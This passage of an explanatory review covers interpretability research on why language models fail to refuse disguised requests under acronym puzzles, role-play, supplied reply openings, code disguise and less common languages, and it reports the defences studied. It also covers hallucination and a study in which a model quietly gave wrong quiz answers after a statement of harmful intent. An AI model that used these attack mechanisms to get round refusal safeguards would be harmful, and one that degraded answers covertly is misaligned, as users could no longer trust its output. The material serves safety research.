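They tested this by setting groups of features to negative ten times their original activity. When they did this to the features for saying "bomb", the features for saying "making" fell to 1% of their original activity. The model then completed the sentence by refusing a different kind of request, to identify or detect particular individuals or groups.

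When the researchers suppressed the refusal features instead, the features for saying "making" became inactive, and the model said it wouldn't help with bomb detection. The user had asked about this, but the model doesn't normally refuse to discuss it. The sentence was still a refusal because the model was under pressure to stay coherent with the opening words it had already written. In the acronym case, the same pressure had kept the model giving instructions until the end of the sentence. Pressure towards coherence can therefore help or harm safety, depending on how the sentence begins.

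### What the second graph could not explain

The graph showed that the spaced-out word caused an unusual refusal, but not why. A feature for bombs appeared to activate several harmful-request features, but it was even more active on the plain question about detecting a bomb, which the model answered. When the researchers ignored this feature and traced the earliest harmful-request features further back, they reached mostly error nodes.

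Anthropic suggests that the spaced-out word may resemble jailbreaks that the model learned to refuse during training. If so, the model might have a feature for disguised text that activates the harmful-request features, but the researchers found no direct evidence of one. The steering tests support their account of how the model chose the word "creating", but the original cause of the refusal remains unknown.

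The researchers also found a problem with some of the feature labels. In the public examples, one feature seemed to be specifically about making bombs. When the researchers wrote more varied prompts, the feature was at least as active on a username and computer code containing the word "bomb" as on a question about how to make a bomb. They had used a different set of examples to label the features in their graphs, which helped them avoid this mistake.

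Similar labelling errors would weaken the explanation of the acronym jailbreak, which depends on distinguishing features for making a bomb from features for bombs in general. The steering results partly support this distinction, because the two kinds of feature had different effects. But the researchers activated only one of the features for making a bomb in the main test, and a feature can influence refusal without representing exactly what its label describes.

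### How far the case generalises

The acronym case is one prompt on a model released in October 2024. Even on that model, replacing one word of the puzzle with another with the same first letter made the model likely to refuse soon after "To make a bomb". Lindsey and colleagues expect different jailbreaks to use different mechanisms, so the full sequence of stages shouldn't be treated as a general account of jailbreaks.

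Some of the individual stages have parallels in other models. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) tested ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters on harmful requests rewritten in a different script or with altered spelling. On average, the models refused 93.2% of the requests in Arabic script and 25.4% of the same requests in Latin letters. Qwen3-4B refused only about 5% of the rewritten Arabic requests, yet it chose the right meaning from four similar options 78.5% of the time. It could recover the meaning when asked, but usually didn't use it when replying.

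Bin Safi then asked five of the models to convert each request back to its normal form and sent each model its own conversion as a new request. Refusals increased in 11 of 15 combinations of model and type of rewriting. In the Hindi test, for example, Gemma-3-4B's refusal rate rose from 34% to 86%. Claude also decoded the hidden word in the acronym case, but wrote only the name of the object. In Bin Safi's test, the decoded text contained the whole request, with the action and its object together. This difference may explain why decoding increased refusals in that test but did not immediately lead Claude to refuse.

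The comparison is limited because the open models mostly wrote about something else when they failed to refuse. Only 1.0% of all their responses contained specific harmful content. Failing to use the meaning of a request can keep a model from giving a harmful answer as well as from refusing. To partially comply, Claude had to miss the danger at first and then understand enough to start answering.

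Evidence from other models also suggests that sentence breaks matter. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, tested six open-weight models and found that when a reply contained both harmful content and a refusal, the refusal usually came after the end of a sentence. They also identified neurons whose activity correlated with sentence-ending punctuation. In two models with about 4 billion parameters, doubling these neurons' activity led to more immediate refusals, while quadrupling it produced unrelated text. This supports a causal link between ending a sentence and refusing, although it doesn't show that the neurons serve the same function as Claude's new-sentence features.

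Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, found a similar competition in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct between attention heads that support refusal and heads that support continuing the text. In the Llama model, amplifying three of the refusal heads fivefold reduced one jailbreak's success rate on a set of harmful requests from 58% to 16%. Amplifying continuation heads increased the success rate.

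Part of this result follows from how Deng and colleagues defined the groups. They sorted the heads by whether removing them made the jailbreak more or less successful, so we would expect amplifying them to have the opposite effect. They also limited each reply to 32 tokens, which is often too short to include a refusal that comes after the first sentence. Their experiments support the idea of a competition but provide little evidence about when that competition ends in refusal.

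Other results suggest that a model can continue to represent harm while it is writing a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) proposes a defence that interrupts such an answer by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The paper reports that this restores refusal, and that the model's activations at the inserted marker distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones much better than its activations at the last word it wrote. The marker probably does more than a full stop, since it signals the start of a whole reply, but both are boundaries in the text that make it easier for the model to refuse.

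Models that reason in writing before they answer may have another chance to catch a hidden request. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) finds that information about harm remains readable throughout this reasoning, while the MLP layers write a strong refusal signal only when the answer begins. A model that decoded the acronym while reasoning could therefore connect the topic with the request before it started writing instructions. The prompt used on Claude 3.5 Haiku required an immediate answer, which ruled this out, and none of these studies tested the same puzzle on a model that reasons first.

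## How different jailbreaks defeat refusal

The acronym puzzle made Claude 3.5 Haiku slower to connect a dangerous topic with a request. Other jailbreaks give the model a character to play, disguise the request as code, or supply the first words of the answer. Researchers disagree about whether these methods share one mechanism. The evidence suggests that they disrupt different steps between recognising harm and refusing, and that the model often still represents the harm while it complies.

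### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to avoid harm, and a prompt can put these aims in conflict. For example, it can ask for a cheerful, agreeable opening, which is harmless in itself but is rarely followed by a refusal in ordinary text. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form.

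Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 requests based on the developers' safety tests. For every request, at least one method got an on-topic answer from each model. On a new set of 317 requests, at least one of the three best methods worked for 96% of the requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. The researchers labelled the answers by hand but didn't score their accuracy.

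Control experiments support the competing objectives explanation. Replacing the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-4 from 22% to 6%. Another attack restricted the words the model could use to refuse, and reversing those instructions cut its success rate from 25% to zero. The results for requests written in a standard text encoding fit mismatched generalisation. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually failed to understand these requests, while GPT-4 understood them well enough to answer 34% of the harmful ones.

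All three models are more than three years old, and Wei and colleagues couldn't look inside them. A simplified model shows what the two causes might mean in terms of circuits. Let $L$ be the lead, in logits, of refusing over answering:

$$L = g\,s - c$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the harm features, $g$ is how strongly they drive refusal, and $c$ is the support that other circuits give to answering. Competing objectives raise $c$. Mismatched generalisation lowers $s$ if the harm features don't respond to the unusual text. If they do respond but their link to refusal is weak on that text, it lowers $g$.

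Suppose $s = 4$, $g = 2$ and $c = 3$. The lead is 5, and the model refuses about 99% of the time. Halving $s$ lowers the refusal rate to 73%, adding 3 to $c$ lowers it to 88%, and doing both lowers it to 12%. Two methods that each usually fail could therefore succeed together, as *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also proposes.

The 2023 results are mixed on whether jailbreak methods reinforce each other. Wei and colleagues combined the agreeable opening, the restrictions on wording and the encoding. If the three methods had worked independently, at least one would have succeeded on about 61% of requests on GPT-4 and 48% on Claude. The combination succeeded on 56% on GPT-4 and 66% on Claude, so only the Claude result suggests that the methods reinforced each other. Adding more methods raised the success rates to 94% on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude.

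### Losing the harm signal, the refusal signal or both

Models represent harm and refusal separately, so researchers can check which of the two a jailbreak changes. *HARC*, published in July 2026, did this for three kinds of jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It calculated a harm direction and a refusal direction from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, reading harm at the end of the request and refusal at the chat-format tokens that follow it. In Llama, the two directions are closely aligned around layer 12 but nearly perpendicular in the late layers, where one can change without the other.

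The table shows the pattern at layer 27 of Llama, for attacks that succeeded:

| Kind of jailbreak | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| persona framing | high | low | strong |
| automated rewriting of the request | low | high | strong |
| disguise as code | low | low | weak to moderate |

Persona framing seems to break the link between harm and refusal, while the code disguise keeps the model from representing the harm. The paper concludes that jailbreaks work by suppressing the harm signal, the refusal signal, or both before the answer begins. Automated rewriting is harder to explain because the model complied even though its refusal signal was active, which shows that an active refusal signal in a late layer doesn't guarantee a refusal. The model may need both signals to refuse, or the rewritten context's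 support for answering may outweigh the refusal signal.

In two of the three cases, both signals return strongly during the answer. The researchers take this to mean that the model detects the harm too late to switch to a refusal. However, they measured each kind of jailbreak at the token where its signals peaked, which shows that the signals return at some point but not that they return too late. *Any-Depth Alignment* could still restore refusal partway through an answer, so a late signal may be usable if something prompts the model to act on it.

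### Role-play and the start of the reply

Persona framing leaves the harm signal intact at the end of the request, so the signal must lose its influence later. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) compared the request with the tokens that open the assistant's reply. They tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 920 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one of similar topic and form. Without role-play, average refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4%, depending on the model and benchmark. Four role-play settings reduced them to between 0% and 10.4%.

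Let $r$ be the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests without role-play, and $\delta$ the same difference with role-play. The researchers measured how much of the original contrast remained:

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}$$

A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction. When role-play had overcome a refusal, the score in the late layers of three of the models was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the reply. When the model still refused, the score at the start of the reply was 0.26 to 0.30, so a model can still refuse after losing most of the contrast.

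Chowdhury and colleagues brought back refusal in up to 100% of cases by restoring the missing contrast at the start of the reply, and prevented up to 96.8% of refusals by removing the contrast from plain requests. These figures are best cases, because the researchers tested the changes on the same requests they had used to calculate them.

They also divided each role-play prompt into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations. Without a persona, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. The scenario and the instructions each had a larger effect when the other was present, so they interact in the sense defined earlier. Adding the persona to both raised compliance by only another 12.4 points.

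In Llama-3.1-8B, the scenario acts partly through three attention heads in one layer. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from the same prompt without the scenario reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 points on 258 held-out requests, while replacing random groups of heads had no comparable effect. The reverse swap, which put the heads' outputs from the scenario prompt into the prompt without it, raised compliance by only 20.5 points, so these heads don't reproduce the scenario's full effect.

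The closing instructions depend on other components. In a smaller test on 32 requests, replacing one MLP layer's output reduced harmful compliance by 40.6 percentage points, replacing a group of heads reduced it by 34.4, and replacing both reduced it by 53.1. The joint reduction is 21.9 points less than the sum of the separate reductions, so the layer and the heads may have overlapping functions. But the joint reduction is also limited because compliance can't fall below zero. Replacing the MLP layer's output had the same effect when the researchers held the heads at their original values, so the layer's effect doesn't seem to depend on changing the heads.

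Some of the difference between role-play and plain requests may come from a missing system message, because the plain prompts for Llama and Qwen included a short one and the role-play prompts didn't. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either condition. The activations that role-play changes aren't specific to harm. Shifting them to counteract the scenario raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

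### Answers begun on the model's behalf

An attacker who can write the first words of the reply can supply an agreeable opening instead of relying on the model to produce one. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied this attack in four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, with some further tests at 7 and 14 billion. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a short agreeable opening reduced refusals from 100 to 3 out of 100 harmful requests.

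The harm signal at the request was as strong as before because words added after the request can't change the activations there. The attack must therefore affect what happens afterwards.

To find out when refusal fails, Kwon calculated the average difference between the model's activations when it refused normally and when it followed the supplied opening. He estimated this difference from 260 requests and added it to the activations during the attack on 100 others. The table shows how often refusal returned:

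| Where the change was made | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Phi-3-mini (3.8B) |
|---|---|---|
| first generated token only | 13% | 4% |
| first half of the response | 74% | 69% |
| whole response | 78% | 71% |
| random change of equal size | 0% | 2% |

In Qwen, the same change to the first half raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%. The experiments cover only the beginning of the reply, so "first half" is misleading. In a related test, the response was the supplied opening plus 18 generated tokens, and the first half ended after about seven of the generated tokens. The decision whether to refuse therefore extends beyond the first token, but the results provide little evidence about the middle of a long answer.

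In that related test, Kwon added only the harm direction. This restored refusal in 42% of cases when he added it over the first half and in 6% when he added it over the second half, even at double strength. He also tried a cruder intervention, replacing the activations at the start of the response with their average from either harmful or harmless prompts. Both averages restored refusal in every case because the replacement itself disrupted the attack, which shows why the random control in the main experiment matters.

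The supplied opening keeps influencing the model through attention. When Kwon blocked attention from the first few generated tokens to the opening, the refusal rate rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of replies with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. When he instead removed an equal amount of attention to other tokens, the refusal rate was 1%.

He then repeated the test on the base version of the model, which has no safety training. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while removing an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. A 7-billion-parameter base model gave similar results. Much of the attack's power therefore comes from the model's ordinary tendency to continue text consistently, as Wei and colleagues had suggested. This learned interaction helps the model in most contexts, and explaining it doesn't require interference between overlapping features.

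With a weaker opening, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 requests and answered 29, and it was somewhat more likely to refuse those with a stronger harm signal. In the simplified model, the strong opening had made $c$ so large that differences in $s$ hardly mattered.

### Uneven refusal across languages

Many models refuse a harmful request in English but comply with the same request in a language less common in their training data, even without any elaborate disguise. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) looked for the cause in Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and Indian languages that reasons in writing before it answers. They used 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

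The harm directions were nearly the same in all six languages. At layer 11 of 19, their cosine similarity was about 0.95 between pairs of Indian languages and 0.90 between English and the others. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction and was largest in the final layers.

The languages differed more in those layers. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers send each token through a few of many small networks called experts. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use was most closely related to harm. The overlap between English and the Indian languages, measured as intersection over union (IoU), fell from 0.43 at layer 11 to 0.03 at the last layer, about the level expected by chance. A model could therefore recognise harm in the same way across languages but write the refusal through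 parts that work better in some languages than in others. This remains a hypothesis, because they didn't swap experts between languages to test it.

They conclude that the gap between languages is not a failure to detect harm, but one of their own experiments makes this less certain. They added the harm direction at a middle layer every time the model generated a token, and refusal returned on 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered. A random direction of equal size restored refusal on about 13%, and the harm direction caused refusals on only 4% of harmless requests. Since strengthening the harm signal restored refusal, the original signal may have been too weak. The languages share the harm direction, but the contrast between harmful and harmless requests was about 50% to 70% larger in English than in the others.

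The effect of adding the harm direction in a single pass faded before the last layer. Kompella and Mahajan infer that refusal builds up as the model generates text. They also found that attention in the last layer worked against refusal. Halving its output restored refusal in 54% of cases and made the model's predictions on ordinary text only slightly worse.

A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had a similar gap, complying with 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English. It also had a late component that promoted refusal and another that opposed it. The researchers ran this model without written reasoning, so these results don't test their claim about how refusal builds up over time.

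### Training harm and refusal to rise together

If attacks exploit a weak link between harm and refusal, strengthening that link should make them less successful. The training method in *HARC* tries to do this. For a harmful prompt, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine similarities between the model's activations and its harm and refusal directions. The method adds this penalty:

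$$\max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

The penalty disappears only when both similarities reach the target $m$. For harmless prompts, the method penalises positive values of either similarity. It applies the same rules to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the response, so that a harm signal appearing only during the answer can also lead to refusal. Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

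The penalty trains the model to activate the harm and refusal signals on the same prompts. It treats the two signals separately, so it doesn't directly require one to cause the other. After training, the harm and refusal directions were more closely aligned in the trained layers and later layers.

The researchers tested the method on four attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that drew a harmful response, as judged by GPT-4o:

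| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| automated rewriting | 47.0% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 14.0% |
| persuasion | 65.5% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 4.0% |
| nested fiction | 24.5% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| disguise as code | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |
| average | 43.0% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 13.3% |

The method hardly affected the code disguise, which fits the earlier analysis. The model shows little harm or refusal signal on these prompts, so the training has almost nothing to strengthen. The model would first have to learn to recognise the disguised harm.

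Average scores on general ability tests stayed about the same. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama's refusal rate fell from 10.9% to 3.5% and Qwen's fell from 9.1% to 2.6%. Another method that reshapes internal representations stopped more attacks on average, but it made Llama refuse 87.8% of these harmless requests and Qwen refuse all of them.

Much of the improvement against attacks may come from ordinary training on refusals. Standard fine-tuning on the same data reduced the average attack success rate to 15.7% in Llama and 25.7% in Qwen. The full method reduced it further and caused far fewer needless refusals, but it also included the term that preserved harmless answers, so the penalty may not explain all of the difference. Versions that trained only the prompt or only the response stopped roughly as many attacks as the full method. Training both mainly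 reduced needless refusals, which weakens the argument that training the response is needed to catch attacks the prompt signal misses.

In Llama-3.1-70B, the method reduced the code disguise's success rate from 68.8% to 24.2% and the other three attacks' success rates to below 1%. The researchers didn't test the method against attackers who knew about it and adapted. An attacker who could retrain the model could undo the protection with about 160 harmful examples.

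### Do these attacks share a mechanism?

He, Xu and colleagues (2024) make the broadest comparison in *JailbreakLens*. They tested seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. In each model, they identified an attention head that supports refusal and another that supports an agreeable answer, and they concluded that every attack weakens the refusal head and strengthens the other. A later version, *JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, extends this work.

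Their figures for Llama-2-7B show a less uniform pattern. In this table, 1 is the refusal head's normal level on harmful prompts and the agreement head's normal level on safe ones:

| Kind of attack | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| optimised suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| automated rewriting | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| nested fiction | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| rewriting inside another task | 0.38 | 1.00 |
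| disguise as code completion | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| evolutionary search | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| mutated templates | 0.28 | 0.07 |

All the attacks shift the balance towards answering, but in different ways. The optimised suffix and automated rewriting strengthen the agreement head and leave the refusal head fully active. Evolutionary search and mutated templates weaken refusal with almost no gain in agreement. The other three attacks weaken refusal and strengthen agreement.

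He and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish harmful from safe prompts by their activations. Across the five models, prompts that the classifier scored as safer had larger shifts in the two heads, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. Some of this correlation is built into the method, because the researchers chose the heads by how strongly each head promoted words associated with the classifier's direction. The correlation also doesn't show that either change causes the other.

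Ball et al. (2026) make a stronger case for a common mechanism. They derived a direction from one class of jailbreak and found that it could weaken attacks from quite different classes. They also found evidence that effective jailbreaks reduce the model's perception of harm. However, the same intervention could stop attacks that succeed for different reasons. For example, a change that supports refusal late in the model might counter both an attack that hides the harm and one that breaks the link between harm and refusal.

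*JBSHIELD* (2025) gives a competing account in which jailbreak prompts activate a representation of harm and a separate "jailbreak concept" at the same time. This account fits persona framing better than it fits the code disguise. It can't explain attacks that begin the model's answer for it, because those attacks add nothing to the prompt.

Some disagreements probably arise because researchers measure in different places. *HARC* reports a low harm signal for automated rewriting, while He and colleagues' classifier still marks such prompts as harmful in Llama-2-7B's final layers. Their classifier reads the last token of the whole prompt, close to where *HARC* measures refusal, and two of its three versions produce directions associated with words such as "Sorry" and "Sure". It may be detecting refusal as well as harm. If so, the two results agree that automated rewriting leaves a refusal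 signal active.

Studies also define refusal differently. The harm and refusal directions are closely aligned in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B but nearly perpendicular throughout Sarvam-30B. Both Llama directions come from comparing harmful with harmless requests, so we would expect them to share some information about harm. For Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan instead compared replies that refused with replies that complied. We would need to compare the models using the same definition of refusal to tell how separate harm and refusal are.

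The studies agree more on timing. In role-play, the contrast between harmful and harmless requests weakens after the request and before the reply starts. A supplied opening to the reply has most of its effect in the next few tokens, and refusal in Sarvam-30B seems to develop as the model writes. These results suggest that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply because that information doesn't control the start of the reply. The code disguise is the main exception, because the harm signal is already weak when the model finishes reading the prompt.

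### What larger models might change

None of these studies examined the internals of a leading commercial model. Most of the detailed experiments used models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Sarvam-30B is larger, but it activates only a few of its experts for each token. *HARC* tested its training method on models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, but these are open models from 2024.

Larger models may be better at recognising disguised harm, but the existing evidence mostly suggests that they are also better at following the disguise. GPT-4 answered encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read, and the code disguise succeeded about twice as often on Llama-3.1-70B as on the 8-billion-parameter version. Size doesn't help every attack, though. One role-play method that worked on 97% of requests in GPT-3.5 Turbo never worked on Claude v1.3, which had probably received training against harmful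 role-play and refused even a harmless request in the same format.

The effect of supplied openings also varied with model size and training. With the same opening, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 3% of requests and the 7-billion-parameter version refused 24%. Blocking attention to the opening still reduced harmful content in the larger model, but it didn't reliably restore refusals. The opening reduced refusals from 100% to 15% in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium.

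Written reasoning could also change the timing. A model that reasons first has more time to connect a disguised request with its harm, but it also produces more text that an attacker can influence. The main role-play experiments turned reasoning off in the one model that offered it, and the supplied openings directly affected the start of the answer. Running the same attacks with and without reasoning, and measuring harm and refusal throughout, would show whether the extra time strengthens the link between harm and refusal.

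## Hallucinations, withheld answers and other failures of interacting circuits

In a jailbreak, circuits that are useful in other contexts combine to produce an answer the developers tried to prevent. Similar failures occur when the request is harmless and nobody is attacking the model. A model may invent a fact because it recognises a name, or choose the wrong option in a quiz because the user mentioned a harmful plan. It may also drift into unrelated text after one word appears too many times, or fail a test of knowledge it still has.

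### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

Language models often make up facts, which researchers call hallucination. Pretraining encourages this because a model that predicts text does better by guessing something plausible than by admitting ignorance. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about an unknown person, "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", outside the chat format, and it continued with "Pickleball". Sentences like this usually end with a sport, so a random sport is a sensible prediction.

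In a chat, the same model apologises and says it can't find a record of a sports figure with that name. Lindsey and colleagues traced the first word of the apology and found two competing paths. One starts from features for sports and raises the logits of the names of sports. The other, which has the stronger effect on this prompt, runs through a group of "can't answer" features that are active when the assistant questions a user's premise or lacks the information to reply.

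The "can't answer" features seem to be on by default, because they receive input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a person and an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names make them more active. The unfamiliar-name features also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, since a general feature for first names helps activate them.

Something must therefore turn these features off when the model can answer correctly. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, features related to Jordan activated features for known entities and known answers, which inhibited the "can't answer" features. The model replied "Basketball".

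The "can't answer" response is on by default, and it fails when the model suppresses it by mistake. Unlike that response, the circuit for refusing harmful requests has to be turned on by harm features.

Steering largely supported this account. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes answered with words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

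Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt didn't make the model decline, even though those features support the "can't answer" features in the graph for Batkin. Many of the effects required steering features much more strongly than they normally activate. Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only part of the mechanism.

Even if this account is right, the circuit can fail because the known-entity features respond to a name, while answering correctly requires a particular fact about the person. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that other people had written. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, the model said it could not confidently name one.

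| Question | Known-answer features | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | active | right answer |
| Michael Batkin's sport | too weak to suppress "can't answer" | says it doesn't know |
| a paper by Josh Batson | inactive | says it doesn't know |
| a paper by Andrej Karpathy | several active, but weaker than for Jordan | names a paper he didn't write |

A simplified model shows how a partly familiar name could cause this error. Let $D$ be the lead, in logits, of declining over answering:

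$$D = d - k f - a$$

Here $d$ is the default support for declining, $f$ is the activity of the known-entity features, $k$ is how strongly they suppress that default, and $a$ is the support for the most plausible answer. Suppose $d = 6$, $k = 10$ and $a = 1$. For an unknown name, $f = 0$ and the model declines about 99% of the time. For a very familiar name, $f = 1$ and it answers about 99% of the time. At $f = 0.7$, it still answers about 88% of the time. The formula gives the same probabilities whether or not the answer is true.

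When Lindsey and colleagues strongly suppressed the known-entity and known-answer features on the Karpathy prompt, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. When they activated the known-answer features on the Batson prompt, the model invented a paper, and the effect grew with the strength of the steering. These tests are good evidence that the features affect whether the model answers, but weaker evidence that familiarity caused the original mistake about Karpathy, because the model might also have learned a false association between him and the paper.

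The interaction seems learned and is usually helpful, since a model that recognises a name often knows something about the person. Fine-tuning probably added the default, because the model guesses freely outside the chat format. An outsider could exploit the weakness through the prompt alone, getting a false statement by asking for an obscure detail about a famous person. Lindsey and colleagues studied a natural mistake and did not test how reliably someone could cause one on purpose.

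### Wrong answers after a statement of harmful intent

Refusal features can also interfere with a task while the model still appears to be doing it. In November 2025, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a test of Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each. The model answered every question correctly. When the researchers preceded each question with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

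A model that reliably concealed the right answer would score close to zero, whereas guessing would give about 50%. The score therefore suggests that the model lost its ability to select the right answer, not that it always chose the wrong one. But the average could also be the same if the model consistently withheld some answers and the statement had no effect on the others.

The researchers first checked whether the model still represented the right answer. Claude has "correct answer" features, which normally activate on the right option. With the harmful statement, these features were weaker overall, but on about 93% of the questions they were still more active on the right option than on the wrong one. The model therefore appears to have had the information it needed in most cases.

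Next, they checked whether a late layer was reversing the choice. If so, the attention heads that normally copy the right option's letter should still have attended mainly to that option. The heads often attended to a wrong option, so the problem had already arisen in the attention mechanism.

An attention score is a sum over pairs of features, so the researchers could look for the pairs responsible. The normal pair, a query-side feature for needing an answer and a key-side "correct answer" feature, was still present. But a second pair now counteracted it, combining a query-side refusal feature with key-side features that detect harm. Anthropic calls the refusal feature "refuse and redirect" because, in ordinary conversations, it is active when the model detects harm and offers an alternative.

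The researchers compared this pair with 1,000 random pairs at one of the heads. The interaction between the refusal feature and the harm features was 3.4 standard deviations below the random average, so it strongly reduced attention. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" features. It therefore lowers attention to whatever the model has marked as harmful, not to correct answers as such. The correct option is presumably marked more strongly because it is the one that would help the user do harm.

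Leaving out all the other pairs, the attention score of option $k$ is

$$s_k = p_k - r\,h_k$$

where $p_k$ is the normal pull towards the option, $r$ is the activity of the refusal feature, and $h_k$ is the combined effect of the harm features on that option. Suppose the normal pull is 3 for the right option and 1 for the wrong one. If the head attends only to these two options, the right one receives about 88% of its attention. Now suppose the refusal feature is active at $r = 1$ and the harm features contribute 3 on the right option and 1 on the wrong one. Both scores fall to zero, and the head divides its attention equally.

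Steering supported this account. Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads gave the same result, and attention moved back towards the right option. This is good evidence that the refusal feature acts through attention, but intervening on one feature doesn't show that every wrong answer had this cause.

The key side was harder to control. Suppressing the identified harm feature on the correct option did not consistently undo the effect. But activating the same feature on the wrong option, to make it appear more harmful, raised accuracy to 81%. This intervention had to start at an earlier layer and cover more layers than steering the refusal feature did.

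This may be because the model spreads its assessment of harm over many features. In the formula, setting $r$ to zero removes the whole penalty, while removing one of ten equal harm features leaves 90% of it. The researchers also found that the refusal feature interacts with the parts of the activations that their features don't capture, so they may have missed some of the harm signal.

The base model answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements. Fine-tuning therefore produced the behaviour, but the researchers don't know whether it created the mechanism or extended one that already existed. The developers probably didn't intend to teach the model to give wrong answers. They may have trained it to turn away from harmful material, and the interaction it learned may have affected heads that it also uses for multiple-choice questions. This side effect could occur without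 interference between overlapping features.

The same mechanism may operate in other settings. When the researchers searched for other features that reduce attention when paired with the refusal feature, they found one for users who list medical symptoms. Claude typically declines to diagnose these users and refers them to a doctor, and its attention heads don't attend to the symptoms by default. A similar pattern appeared when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a legitimate one. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, comparable to a short talk at a lab meeting.

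An outsider who controls a document that the model reads could try to exploit this failure by adding a statement of harmful intent. The user might then receive a wrong answer with no sign of a refusal. The experiment doesn't show how well this would work, because its statements were about the user's own intentions and the model had only two options to choose from.

### A word repeated too many times

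Attention can also fail for reasons unrelated to harm. A model asked to repeat one word many times may eventually write unrelated text. Researchers found in 2023 that such repetition could make ChatGPT reveal passages memorised from its training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the failure to the circuit that identifies the first token of a text.

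An attention head has to distribute all of its attention, even when no earlier token is useful. Many models direct the excess to the first token, which contributes little to the head's output. Researchers call this token an attention sink, and earlier work found that it helps models write fluently.

Yona and colleagues found that the sink forms in two stages. The first attention layer marks the first token. One or two neurons in an early MLP layer then respond to the mark and add very large values to the residual stream at that position. These values attract attention in later layers. The researchers found such neurons in four LLaMA and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When they set the neurons' activity to zero, the unusually large activations shrank both at the first token and at repeated words, so the same neurons are responsible in both cases.

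In LLaMA-2, the first layer identifies the first token indirectly, through heads that tend to attend to any token other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, and the heads' output there contains information from that token alone. At an ordinary later position, the output also contains information from other tokens.

A long repetition removes this difference. Suppose a text begins with some other tokens and continues with $n$ copies of one word. Each copy contributes the same vector $v$, so a head's output at the last copy is

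$$o = (1-\varepsilon)\,v + \varepsilon\,\bar{v}$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the weighted average of what the other tokens contribute and $\varepsilon$ is their share of the attention. If there are five other tokens, and each has a score 4 higher than a copy's, their share is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{5e^4}{5e^4 + n}$$

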